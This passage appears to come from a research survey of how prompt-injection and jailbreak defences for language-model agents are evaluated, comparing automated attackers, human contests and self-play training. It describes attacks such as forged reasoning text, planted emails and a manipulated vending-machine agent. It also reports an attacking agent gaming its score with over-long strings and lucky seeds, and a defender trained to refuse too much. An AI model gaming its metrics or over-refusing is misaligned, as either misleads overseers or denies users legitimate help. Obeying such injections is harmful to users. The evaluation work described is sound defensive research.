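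Attacking agents that ran on any of three smaller Gemini models never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. Agents that ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13% of cases within that limit, and in 34% with the full budget. A tester who had only the smaller models would therefore have found no successful attacks within 150 queries. The strongest attacker beat each of three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in 99% of cases. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model, so their Gemini results apply to the models rather than the products people use. OpenAI has also built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trains its models against it.

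A failed attack is hard to interpret without some sign that the attack was working. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, reports an adaptive attack whose search never received a signal that could tell a better attempt from a worse one. The paper leaves those runs out of its results and claims robustness only to static attacks. More designers should do the same. Kurakin and colleagues had similar trouble with the only adaptive attack they could find with public code, which broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo cases against a Gemini model with all its protections on. Their own attack broke 6, using at most 25 queries per case.

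*PIArena* (2026) found that an attack that adapted to feedback outperformed static attacks against nearly all the defences tested. It also found that defences that did well on one benchmark often did poorly on others.

Testing designs that restrict an agent's actions, such as CaMeL, requires attacks on the assumptions behind a guarantee instead of a search for words that get past a model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an attacker who knows the policy should try to forge the labels that record where data came from, persuade the user to approve a bad action, and learn secrets from how the policy reacts. In June 2026, the paper described the outcome under a strong attack as unknown.

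### Why language models are harder to test than image classifiers

Jailbreaks are harder to score than attacks on image classifiers, which succeed if the label is wrong. A jailbreak succeeds if the model's reply is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that even people have trouble judging it, since few can tell whether instructions for a bomb would produce a working one. Prompt injection is easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent called the attacker's tool.

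Jailbreak inputs also have no natural limit. An image attacker has to leave the picture looking almost the same, because replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an attack. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, so the attacker can write a story, hold a long conversation or add pages of nonsense. If the model is downloadable, the attacker can even retrain it. Researchers therefore have no equivalent of the 8-step pixel budget for comparing defences. They also have trouble excluding trivial successes, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence that the user has just typed.

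The lack of a limit also makes it harder to identify a faulty attack by checking whether it still fails with an enormous budget. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that automated text attacks can fail even with no limit on the input, so failure is weaker evidence of a bug.

Attacks in text are hard to search for because an attacker cannot gradually change one word into another, such as "send" into "delete". The gradient method that Zhan and colleagues adapted normally takes 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, for a total of 256,000 queries to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Such searches often miss attacks that exist, so a failed search is weaker evidence for a language-model defence than for an adversarially trained image classifier.

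Researchers cannot read thousands of replies, so they usually ask another language model to judge them. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). Four other automated judges did little better than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

The result is less general than the title suggests. One judge had already marked every reply in the study as a successful attack, rightly or wrongly, so the study had no obvious refusals, which judges handle easily. Still, these are the replies that count as successes in published work. The errors matter most for attacks that try many variations. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts can expect ten false successes on a single request. In one of the study's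 comparisons, the attack that relied on repeated attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards. They could not correct for missed successes, because nobody had labelled the replies that the first judge passed as safe.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attackers can manipulate judges too, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on its instructions and underlying model. An automated attack may manipulate a judge without anyone intending it. When Nasr and colleagues let their reinforcement learner choose both the prompt and the phrase that StruQ's model had to print, the learner began repeating one string many times. Models tend to continue a repetition, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

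Many of the most important models run only on their owners' servers, and the owners can change them without notice. If an attack works in March and fails in June, outsiders cannot tell whether the owner made the model more robust, added a filter or blocked that particular string. They may not be able to repeat the March test.

### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues conclude from these difficulties that research on attacking and defending language models is not making progress. They argue that after ten years, researchers have not solved even the simple problem of defending against tiny changes to images. The field has now moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and they warn that another decade of work may achieve little. They still think an attack on a real product is worth publishing if the danger is clear, even when nobody can define the harm exactly.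 But they think a paper that aims at scientific understanding should choose a problem narrow enough to measure.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but say that protection against the worst attacks has barely improved. Kurakin and colleagues' later results are evidence against this, at least for prompt injection. Against the same strong attacker with the full budget, three successive versions of Gemini Flash resisted in 1%, 6% and 10% of cases, and the more capable Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66%. Google ran these tests on its own models, and a better attack would lower all four numbers. A model that fails in a third of cases is not secure, but the rise from 1% to 66% against an attack this strong is progress.

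Rando and colleagues also see little hope of building defences on principled foundations, because nobody can formally define an attack. Their argument is convincing for jailbreaks but looks too pessimistic for prompt injection, because designs like Garby and colleagues' come with proofs that don't depend on defining the wording of an attack.

Others reply that the problems look harder only because researchers have finally turned from toy problems to real ones. Companies may also be satisfied with several imperfect layers of defence that make harm rare. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers have protected users, but they worry that the layers, and the secrecy around them, keep outsiders from testing whether the system is secure.

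Schwinn and colleagues share most of this diagnosis and give more advice on what to do. They suggest assessing whether an attack can control a model separately from whether the result is harmful. For instance, researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use a word from a fixed list of slurs, which a simple program can check. Or a company could train a model to reveal a key only after a certain hidden input, and ask attackers to extract the key. The researchers would know that a successful attack exists, so a failed search would show a weakness in the search method. Schwinn and colleagues also want public leaderboards, more work on open models, and research access to fixed versions of commercial ones.

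Schwinn and colleagues discuss the main objection to simple tests, which is that such tests can miss the weaknesses that matter, just as image classifiers trained against tiny pixel changes can still fail in fog. People discovered that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models, which automated attacks had not revealed. Models also change so fast that a solution to a small problem may be out of date before anyone can use it. Schwinn and colleagues answer that they want simple tests alongside realistic ones, not in place of them, which seems right.

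In 2025 they also doubted that outsiders would keep breaking published defences as they had with image classifiers, because attacking language models takes so much computing power and labour. That prediction has held up only partly. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences within the year, but many of these researchers worked for companies with plenty of computing power and staff.

Kurakin and colleagues' test is close to what Schwinn and colleagues asked for, since a program can check whether the agent called a particular tool with the right values, without anyone having to decide what counts as harm. But such tests are hard to reproduce, because most teams that build adaptive attacks keep the code or the attacking model private for fear of misuse. Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to discourage the use of attacks that have no public code, while Kurakin and colleagues consider the fear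 of misuse legitimate.

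## Human and automated attackers compared

Few people can build a good attack tailored to a particular defence, and it takes them a long time, so most defences are probably never tested this way. A standard attack that anyone could download would take less work and make results for different defences easier to compare. Researchers who work on image classifiers have had one since 2020. For language models, researchers have tried prize contests, AI agents that write attack programs, and models trained to attack other models.

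### A standard attack for image classifiers

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, and the RobustBench ranking uses it. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks, with the same settings, on every classifier. Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth uses no gradients, but changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that help the attack. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

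Nobody has to tune these attacks. The gradient attacks, called APGD, start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls, so a designer cannot weaken them by choosing a bad step size. If a defence masks its gradients, the patch attack may still succeed, because it needs only the classifier's scores.

One of the two losses is unaffected by the scale of the classifier's scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no labels, but it may make the usual loss so flat that the computer rounds its slope to zero and the attack stops. AutoAttack's alternative divides one difference between scores by another, so the scale cancels out. Suppose the three highest scores are 9, 5 and 1, and the correct label has the 9. The difference between the first and second scores is 4, and the difference between the first and third is 8, so the ratio is 0.5. After multiplication by 100, the differences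 are 400 and 800, and the ratio is still 0.5.

AutoAttack became a minimum test because it is easy to run and removes several choices that defence designers had often got wrong. If it lowers a defence's reported accuracy, the original evaluation was too weak. If it doesn't, the defence may be robust, or it may have a feature that AutoAttack's four attacks handle badly. RobustBench's entry rules are meant to exclude defences with such features, which keeps its ranking credible but leaves those defences without a standard test.

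A standard attack can also become a target, even when everyone is honest. Suppose a designer tries twenty versions of a defence, each with a true robust accuracy of 40%. AutoAttack works properly on nineteen and gives about 41%, but it gets stuck on the twentieth and gives 55%. The designer publishes the twentieth because it scored highest. Nasr and colleagues warn designers not to treat automated attacks as a target, but any attack used for a public ranking will become one to some extent.

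The result of a test also depends on which implementation of an attack is used. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers. Every attack got the same number of queries. For each classifier, the researchers plotted accuracy against the size of the change allowed to the image, combined the best results of all the attacks into one curve, and scored each attack by how close it came to that curve. On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

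Small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss, usually cause such differences. Someone who downloaded the weaker copy could mistakenly report that a defence is strong. Even the 90.9% is relative to the best attack in the collection, which may miss adversarial examples.

### Agents that write attacks

A language model might be able to read a defence and work out what is wrong with it, which AutoAttack cannot do. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 implementations of image defences. Twenty-four came from a self-study course, whose teachers had rewritten published defences as short, tidy exercises. The other 51 were ordinary research code. The language-model agent had to alter 1,000 pictures within the usual limits, and it broke a defence if accuracy fell below half its level on the unaltered pictures.

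An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research defences. (The paper's counts for the second figure vary between 6 and 9 of the 51.) An agent built on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 54% of the exercises but 21% of the research defences. Exercise scores were therefore a poor guide even to which agent would break more research defences.

Much of the difficulty had little to do with security. The agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research defences to accept a picture and return scores in a usable form. It obtained gradients for 22 of these and broke 11. Sixteen defences relied on an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no agent broke any of them, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version did not have. But the agent also lacked insight. When a defence's gradients existed but gave no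 useful direction for an attack, it never found a remedy, although Athalye and colleagues had published several in 2018. Giving the agent an earlier paper that broke the defence did not help much either.

Newer models did better in the conference version of the study, *AutoAdvExBench* by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research defences, and the best group of agents together broke 87% and 37%. Those models date from the first half of 2025 and agents have become much better at programming since, so the scores are probably well out of date. Even with the early agents, an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so designers have little excuse for not trying one before publication.

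However, a break in this benchmark is weaker evidence than a break by an expert. The researchers had to simplify some defences or guess at settings to run so many, and they warn against treating a successful attack as a definitive break of the original defence.

*Claudini* (March 2026) instead used agents to improve the search programs that attackers use. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in most runs, started with the code and scores of 33 published methods and had white-box access to the models it attacked. It proposed a change, wrote the program, ran it within a fixed computing budget and checked the score, repeating this about a hundred times.

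The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a downloadable OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best published attack got 48% of 40 dangerous requests past it, while the best programs from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past. The last two figures are probably a little high, because each comes from the version that did best on the test requests in its run. With only 40 requests, luck can add several percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain the 32-point gap between 48% and 80%.

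In a second experiment, agents practised by making small models print random strings. The programs they wrote also worked against MetaSecAlign, the retrained Llama model that Nasr and colleagues had already broken, although the agents had never practised on that model or on prompt injection. The best programs made the larger version of MetaSecAlign print the attacker's word in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded in 82%.

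Neither experiment changed the conclusion about whether its target was secure, though, because a safety filter that lets 48% of attacks through has already failed, and so has a model that complies with 82% of them. Better search matters most where older attacks fail, and they had not failed against either target.

The agents also relied heavily on human work. Most of their improvements combined published ideas or adjusted settings. Opus 4.6 reduced the loss on its practice task to 0.12 when it had the full collection of attacks, but only to 2.12 when it started from a single older attack, even with internet access. The agents also needed someone to monitor their scores. Late in one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began using longer attack strings than the rules allowed and searching for random seeds that happened to score well. This greatly improved its scores on the practice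 request, but the attacks did not get better on new requests.

*Claudini* argues that this kind of search should be the minimum test for a defence, and that a defence which fails it has no credible claim to robustness. This seems right as a necessary condition, at least where the designer has white-box access. Passing the test is not sufficient, though designers will be tempted to treat it that way, as they have with other standard tests. The method improves an attack only against a score that somebody else has chosen. If the real weakness is in how an agent handles a tool's output, and the score measures only whether a model prints a certain string, more rounds of improvement won't find it.

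Automated attacks can also be too weak to serve as a minimum test for a defence. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, reports that an automated attack called AutoDojo did little better on the AgentDojo tasks than the benchmark's original attacks. The paper therefore leaves that experiment out of its adaptive tests, noting that a different attack might do better. If AutoDojo had been the required minimum, the defence would have passed, but the result would have shown little about its strength.

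### Two comparisons with opposite results

Nasr and colleagues made the most direct comparison between human attackers and a program. Alongside their automated attacks on twelve defences, they held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. The contest and the tests of the automated evolutionary search had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. At least one contestant succeeded in each of these combinations, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

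In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported nearly the reverse. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, succeeded in 84% of prompt-injection scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. According to the technical paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), also called *GPT-Red*, the human attacks came from an earlier public contest. For each scenario, the researchers removed the human-written injection and had GPT-Red write a new one.

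It would be easy to conclude that machines overtook people in nine months. But the two comparisons differ in almost everything:

| | Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Several models, with published defences | GPT-5.1 |
| Automated attacker | Evolutionary search using a general-purpose model | A model trained to attack |
| Its access | Up to 800 queries | Repeated queries to the target |
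| Human success means | Anyone in the contest succeeded | An average over human attacks |
| Automated success | 69% | 84% |
| Human success | 100% | 13% |

How human success is counted probably matters most. If each of 30 people independently has a one in ten chance of breaking a scenario, at least one will break it about 96% of the time, though the average success rate is still 10%. Pooling their results would therefore produce a very high success rate from quite ordinary attackers. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and also compared the search with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people.

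The search had no equivalent of pooling, because it ran only once on each scenario. Three independent runs would raise its success rate from 69% to about 97% if its failures were due only to chance, but more runs would not help if it was incapable of succeeding on the remaining scenarios. Its results varied a lot from run to run, so more runs would probably help somewhat, but nobody measured how much.

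OpenAI's comparison has the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average, so the 13% reflects typical human attacks, not what several hundred people could achieve between them. A security team usually cares more about what the whole group could achieve, since one successful attacker is enough to steal the data.

The human and automated attackers also differed in effort and access. Both could try attacks on the target before submitting a final one. GPT-Red did this through a tool that could return the target's whole response, the probabilities the target had assigned to its words, and comments from other models acting as judges. Contestants saw only the target's response, typed everything by hand, and could move to another scenario when they got bored. GPT-Red may also have trained against the target, because its training opponents were earlier OpenAI models up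 to GPT-5.5, but the scenarios were new to it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest that supplied the human attacks. In it, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and keep its final answer from revealing that anything was wrong. If OpenAI's copy of the contest dropped the second requirement, GPT-Red had an easier task than the human contestants.

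The contest's own success rate depends on the denominator. There were 8,648 successful attacks, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the attacks that contestants chose to submit for judging. (The resemblance to OpenAI's 13% may be a coincidence, since that figure concerns a single model.)

OpenAI's experiment provides better evidence of progress because its scenarios and target stayed the same. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without trying it out. It did considerably better once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Access to the target therefore explains part of the gap between GPT-Red and people, and training explains part of the rest. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

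Unlike in 2025, an automated attacker can now beat the typical entry in a public contest by a wide margin, on scenarios it has not seen. It can also find new kinds of attack. During training, GPT-Red discovered that text imitating the target's private reasoning could make the target treat an attacker's plan as its own. This was new to OpenAI, though another group found it at about the same time. GPT-Red has also worked outside simulations. After practising on a copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a costly new item to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

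Nobody has shown that GPT-Red would beat several hundred motivated people whose successes are pooled, as they were in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues say that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human attackers, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker's persistence can matter as much as who the attacker is. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. A company that published only the single-attempt rate would badly mislead its customers about the danger from a patient attacker.

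If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, which is close to what Gray Swan found. At least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the actual figure was 63%. So some cases must be much harder than others, and the later attempts are mostly made on the hard ones.

Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* attributes the same three figures to coding tasks, and adds that no attack succeeded, even after 200 attempts, when Opus 4.5 operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning on. That is reassuring about those attacks on those tasks, but it is not relevant to a buyer who wants a coding assistant.

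Which of two models looks safer can depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt in every case, while model B always fails in 10% of cases and never in the rest. After one attempt, the attacker succeeds in 5% of cases against A and 10% against B, so A looks twice as safe. After 50 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in about 92% of cases against A and still only 10% against B. Which model is safer in practice depends on whether the system would notice and block an attacker after repeated failures.

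Published rankings don't always reverse. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a prompt-injection benchmark in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%, so the newer model was better by a similar factor at both points. Two models can also perform similarly against one attacker but very differently against another. On the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had almost equal rates within fifteen attempts (20.0% and 20.8%), yet OpenAI found GPT-5.6 much harder for GPT-Red to break than earlier models.

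The value of an attempt also depends on whether the attacker can learn from earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues compared two ways of using the same number of queries with the same attacking model. In one, the model wrote independent attacks and only the best one counted. In the other, it saw each result before writing the next attack. The second method succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. A success rate "within 100 attempts" therefore means little without a description of the feedback the attacker received.

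### What contests leave out

Contests give researchers many different attackers at a modest price. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how attacks transferred between models in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Attacks that beat the most robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks on weak models rarely worked on robust ones. An organiser with limited prize money should therefore have contestants attack the most robust models, then try the successful attacks on the others.

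Contest prizes influence which attacks people look for. In the contest held by Nasr and colleagues, a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest attack on each challenge won $200. This encouraged contestants to keep shortening attacks that already worked. A criminal has no reason to care about length but may care a great deal about staying unnoticed.

It also makes the success rate per submission almost useless for judging a defence. The organisers ran each task with and without a defence, and in several cases attackers did better with the defence in place. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Most of that gap probably arose because different people worked on the two versions, or because contestants resubmitted polished versions of attacks that had worked, rather than because the defence helped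 them. Contestants did not know that a defence might be present, so the contest tested persistence and ingenuity more than knowledge of the defence.

Skill is unevenly spread among human attackers and hard to observe. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. If two or three of them had not taken part, some models would have looked safer. The best attackers may not enter contests, since someone with a reliable way into a popular product can probably sell it for more than the prize, or may prefer to keep it.

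Contests are also short, and the main part of this one lasted two weeks. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, whereas they would have become rarer towards the end if contestants had been running out of ideas. The contest therefore stopped well before anyone could say that the weaknesses were exhausted. It is less clear how many different weaknesses people found, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a trick reworded fifty times could count as fifty successes.

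The contest format most restricts people's choice of attack, which may be where they have the greatest advantage over machines. In Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the organisers had already chosen the user's task, the place for the injection and the harmful action. The attacker wrote only the injected text and got one turn with the agent. A real attacker can look for a different way in, spread an attack over several messages, or choose a goal that no organiser had considered. But contestants could read the conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, which most real attackers would have to find out or guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world. The rates are not a true upper bound even for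 the scenarios tested, because a more skilled attacker could have raised them.

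## Whether training on generated attacks stops new ones

When an automated attacker finds a thousand ways to fool a model, the developer can train the model to resist them. Testing the trained model on attacks that played no part in the training shows whether the developer has anticipated new attacks or only fixed the thousand already found.

Attacks differ in how new they are. The attacking model used in training may write an attack for a task it has not seen, or another group may use an attacker it built independently. An attacker may also refine its attacks against the finished defender, as real attackers do when they can. Adversarially trained image classifiers have resisted even such attackers fairly well, but only when the attacks make tiny changes to pixels.

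### How self-play works

In self-play, an attacking model and a defending model train against each other. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red this way. One round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, such as researching a question on the web, and a model to defend.
2. It picks one place where an outsider could have written something, such as a search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting a password sent to an outside address.
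3. The attacker drafts text for that place, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it. Only the version it finally submits counts.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something no outsider could change. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal. The defender earns one if it resisted and finished the user's task.
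7. The program adjusts both models so that whatever earned a reward becomes more likely, and starts again.

The defender has to finish the task because an agent that stopped work at the first suspicious sentence would otherwise be unbeatable.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe the game formally for jailbreaks. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses one model for both roles. The attacker writes a prompt *a*, the defender replies, and a judge model gives the pair a score *r* between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. They proved that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, then

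*r*(*a*, *D*\*(*a*)) ≥ 0 for every prompt *a*,

where *D*\* is the defender's strategy at the equilibrium and a score of zero or more counts as safe.

The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly zero. At equilibrium, the defender's average score cannot be below zero, because the defender would then do better by refusing everything. The defender also cannot score below that average on any prompt, because the attacker would then switch to that prompt.

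This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It depends on the judge being right, real training may never reach an equilibrium, and a defender that refuses every request satisfies it. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the game for the actual training. Half the requests they started from were harmless, and the attacker's job with those was to make them look dangerous without making them so. The defender gains or loses points for whether its reply is harmful, and again for whether it refused when it should have. If each of these is worth one point, the scores are:

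| Defender | Harmful request | Harmless request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers everything | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A defender that refuses everything loses half the available points but still scores higher than one that answers everything, so the scoring favours refusing too much when a defender can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In one version, Liu and colleagues didn't let the players reason privately before writing, and the trained defender refused too much, answering only 47% of harmless requests that looked harmful.

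Their main version did better. It started from a small Llama model with its refusals removed and mixed some ordinary conversation into the training. Disguised harmful requests from a collection called WildJailbreak then succeeded 24.0% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the same model trained on a fixed set of attacks. On another collection, DAN, the rates were 39.6% and 45.2%. The model trained on fixed attacks had learned to resist those attacks almost perfectly, so its weaker results are good evidence that a model learns more from a changing opponent. But the test prompts were also fixed, and nobody devised new attacks against the finished model. The gap was also widest on WildJailbreak, which had supplied the requests for training.

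### OpenAI's models against OpenAI's attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier use of trained attackers, against a web browser with a built-in agent. The attacking model tried its injections on a simulated agent and could read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders never see. One planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's CEO when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent on attacks of this kind and released the new version to all users.

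OpenAI says some of the attack strategies had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, but this doesn't show that criminals would eventually have used them. The announcement gives no success rates from before and after the training. The company expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

GPT-Red is a much larger version of the same idea. Wallace and colleagues built it from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a range of OpenAI models. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders, it learned to look for each one's weakness, and attacks that beat one model often failed on the others. In a smaller controlled experiment, a defender trained by self-play became more robust than defenders trained against attackers that did not learn.

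OpenAI has trained each new model on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ). It then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red itself. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol, one model in that family, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark, it fails a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. Attacks that imitate the target's private reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now work less than 10% of the time.

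These results all concern attacks from the model that wrote the training data. Wallace and colleagues ran a harder test by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's planted injections and testing it on the stronger half. They also kept some collections of tasks, and all coding-agent tasks, out of the robustness training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. A model that fails on one direct injection in 2,000 can therefore still fail on between one in nine and nearly half of the harder planted ones. GPT-5.6 still generalised, because its training had included none of the attacks it resisted here.

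Another test used the contest scenarios in which GPT-Red had outperformed people at attacking GPT-5.1. This time GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6, and it could query the model and revise its attacks. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that contestants had written, but they had written those attacks for older models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so other changes to the model may explain part of the improvement. GPT-Red also finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so it had no chance to adapt to the new model. A fairer test of lasting protection would train GPT-Red again against GPT-5.6.

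### Attackers that OpenAI did not train

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) comes closest to that test. It used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol. Training raised the attacker's success rate within ten attempts per case from 6.1% to 45.0%. Training against Sol was too expensive, so the attacker trained against Terra was tried on Sol unchanged.

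*On Task, Off Track* (2026) varied the attacker's goal instead. Injections in the AgentDojo benchmark usually have goals unrelated to the user's task. The researchers also tried goals close to the task, where a wrong action looks much like the right one. The table compares the results for GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's own results.

| Attack on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct injections (Sol) | 0.05% of attempts |
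| GPT-Red, contest scenarios | under 4% of attempts |
| *Climbing the Hill*, attacker trained on Terra (Sol) | 7.3% of cases within ten attempts |
| *On Task, Off Track*, usual goals (Sol) | 2.3% of cases within three attempts |
| *On Task, Off Track*, incorrect actions close to the task (Sol) | 32.4% of cases within three attempts |

The rows use different tasks and numbers of attempts, so they can be compared only roughly. The last two are the most comparable, and the success rate rises fourteenfold between them when only the goal changes. Some of those wrong actions would do little damage. When the nearby action was harmful, the rate was 5.7%. The goals that Wallace and colleagues list for GPT-Red's training, such as stealing data and deleting files, mostly look out of place, which may be why the training helped less here. Other companies' models had the same weakness, though, so it isn't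 specific to GPT-Red.

Outside tests also show less clear progress. On the benchmark that Schneier on Security quoted, Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had already been trained against GPT-Red's predecessors. Yet *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested agents that read web pages, found that an attacker allowed up to 64 attempts raised the success rate against it from 0.49% to 65.23%. The training has clearly made some attacks rare, but how much it protects against an attacker who takes a different approach is still uncertain, and the 0.05% figure is a poor estimate of that protection.

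### Many attacks, few techniques

One explanation for such gaps is that the training attacks are too similar. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to reinforcement learning, which rewards success, so an attacker that has found one working attack does best by repeating it. The paper's method separates choosing goals from writing attacks. A language model first lists many goals, with a test for each, and the attacker then earns extra reward when a successful attack differs from its earlier ones in style or tactics.

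That difference is hard to measure. An injection can claim in a thousand different sentences that the user's task is finished and a new one has begun. A model that learns to distrust the claim resists all of them, but it has learned nothing about an injection disguised as an item on a to-do list. Automatic measures of diversity usually compare words or overall similarity of text, so an attacking model can score well by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its own attacking model did this.

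*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes a better defender. It ran RL-Hammer and another tool, PISmith, on 560 practice tasks against the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. *PIPETTE* then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and attacked both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. Under whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

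Forty tasks are too few to establish much. For two separate samples of 40, the 95% confidence interval for a gap of 20 percentage points runs from about −1 to 41 points, and two equally robust models would differ by this much about one time in ten. Here both models faced the same tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends on which tasks each model failed, which cannot be determined from the published totals. If the 19 failed tasks included all 11 that the other model failed, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, compared with about 20% if the two sets did not overlap.

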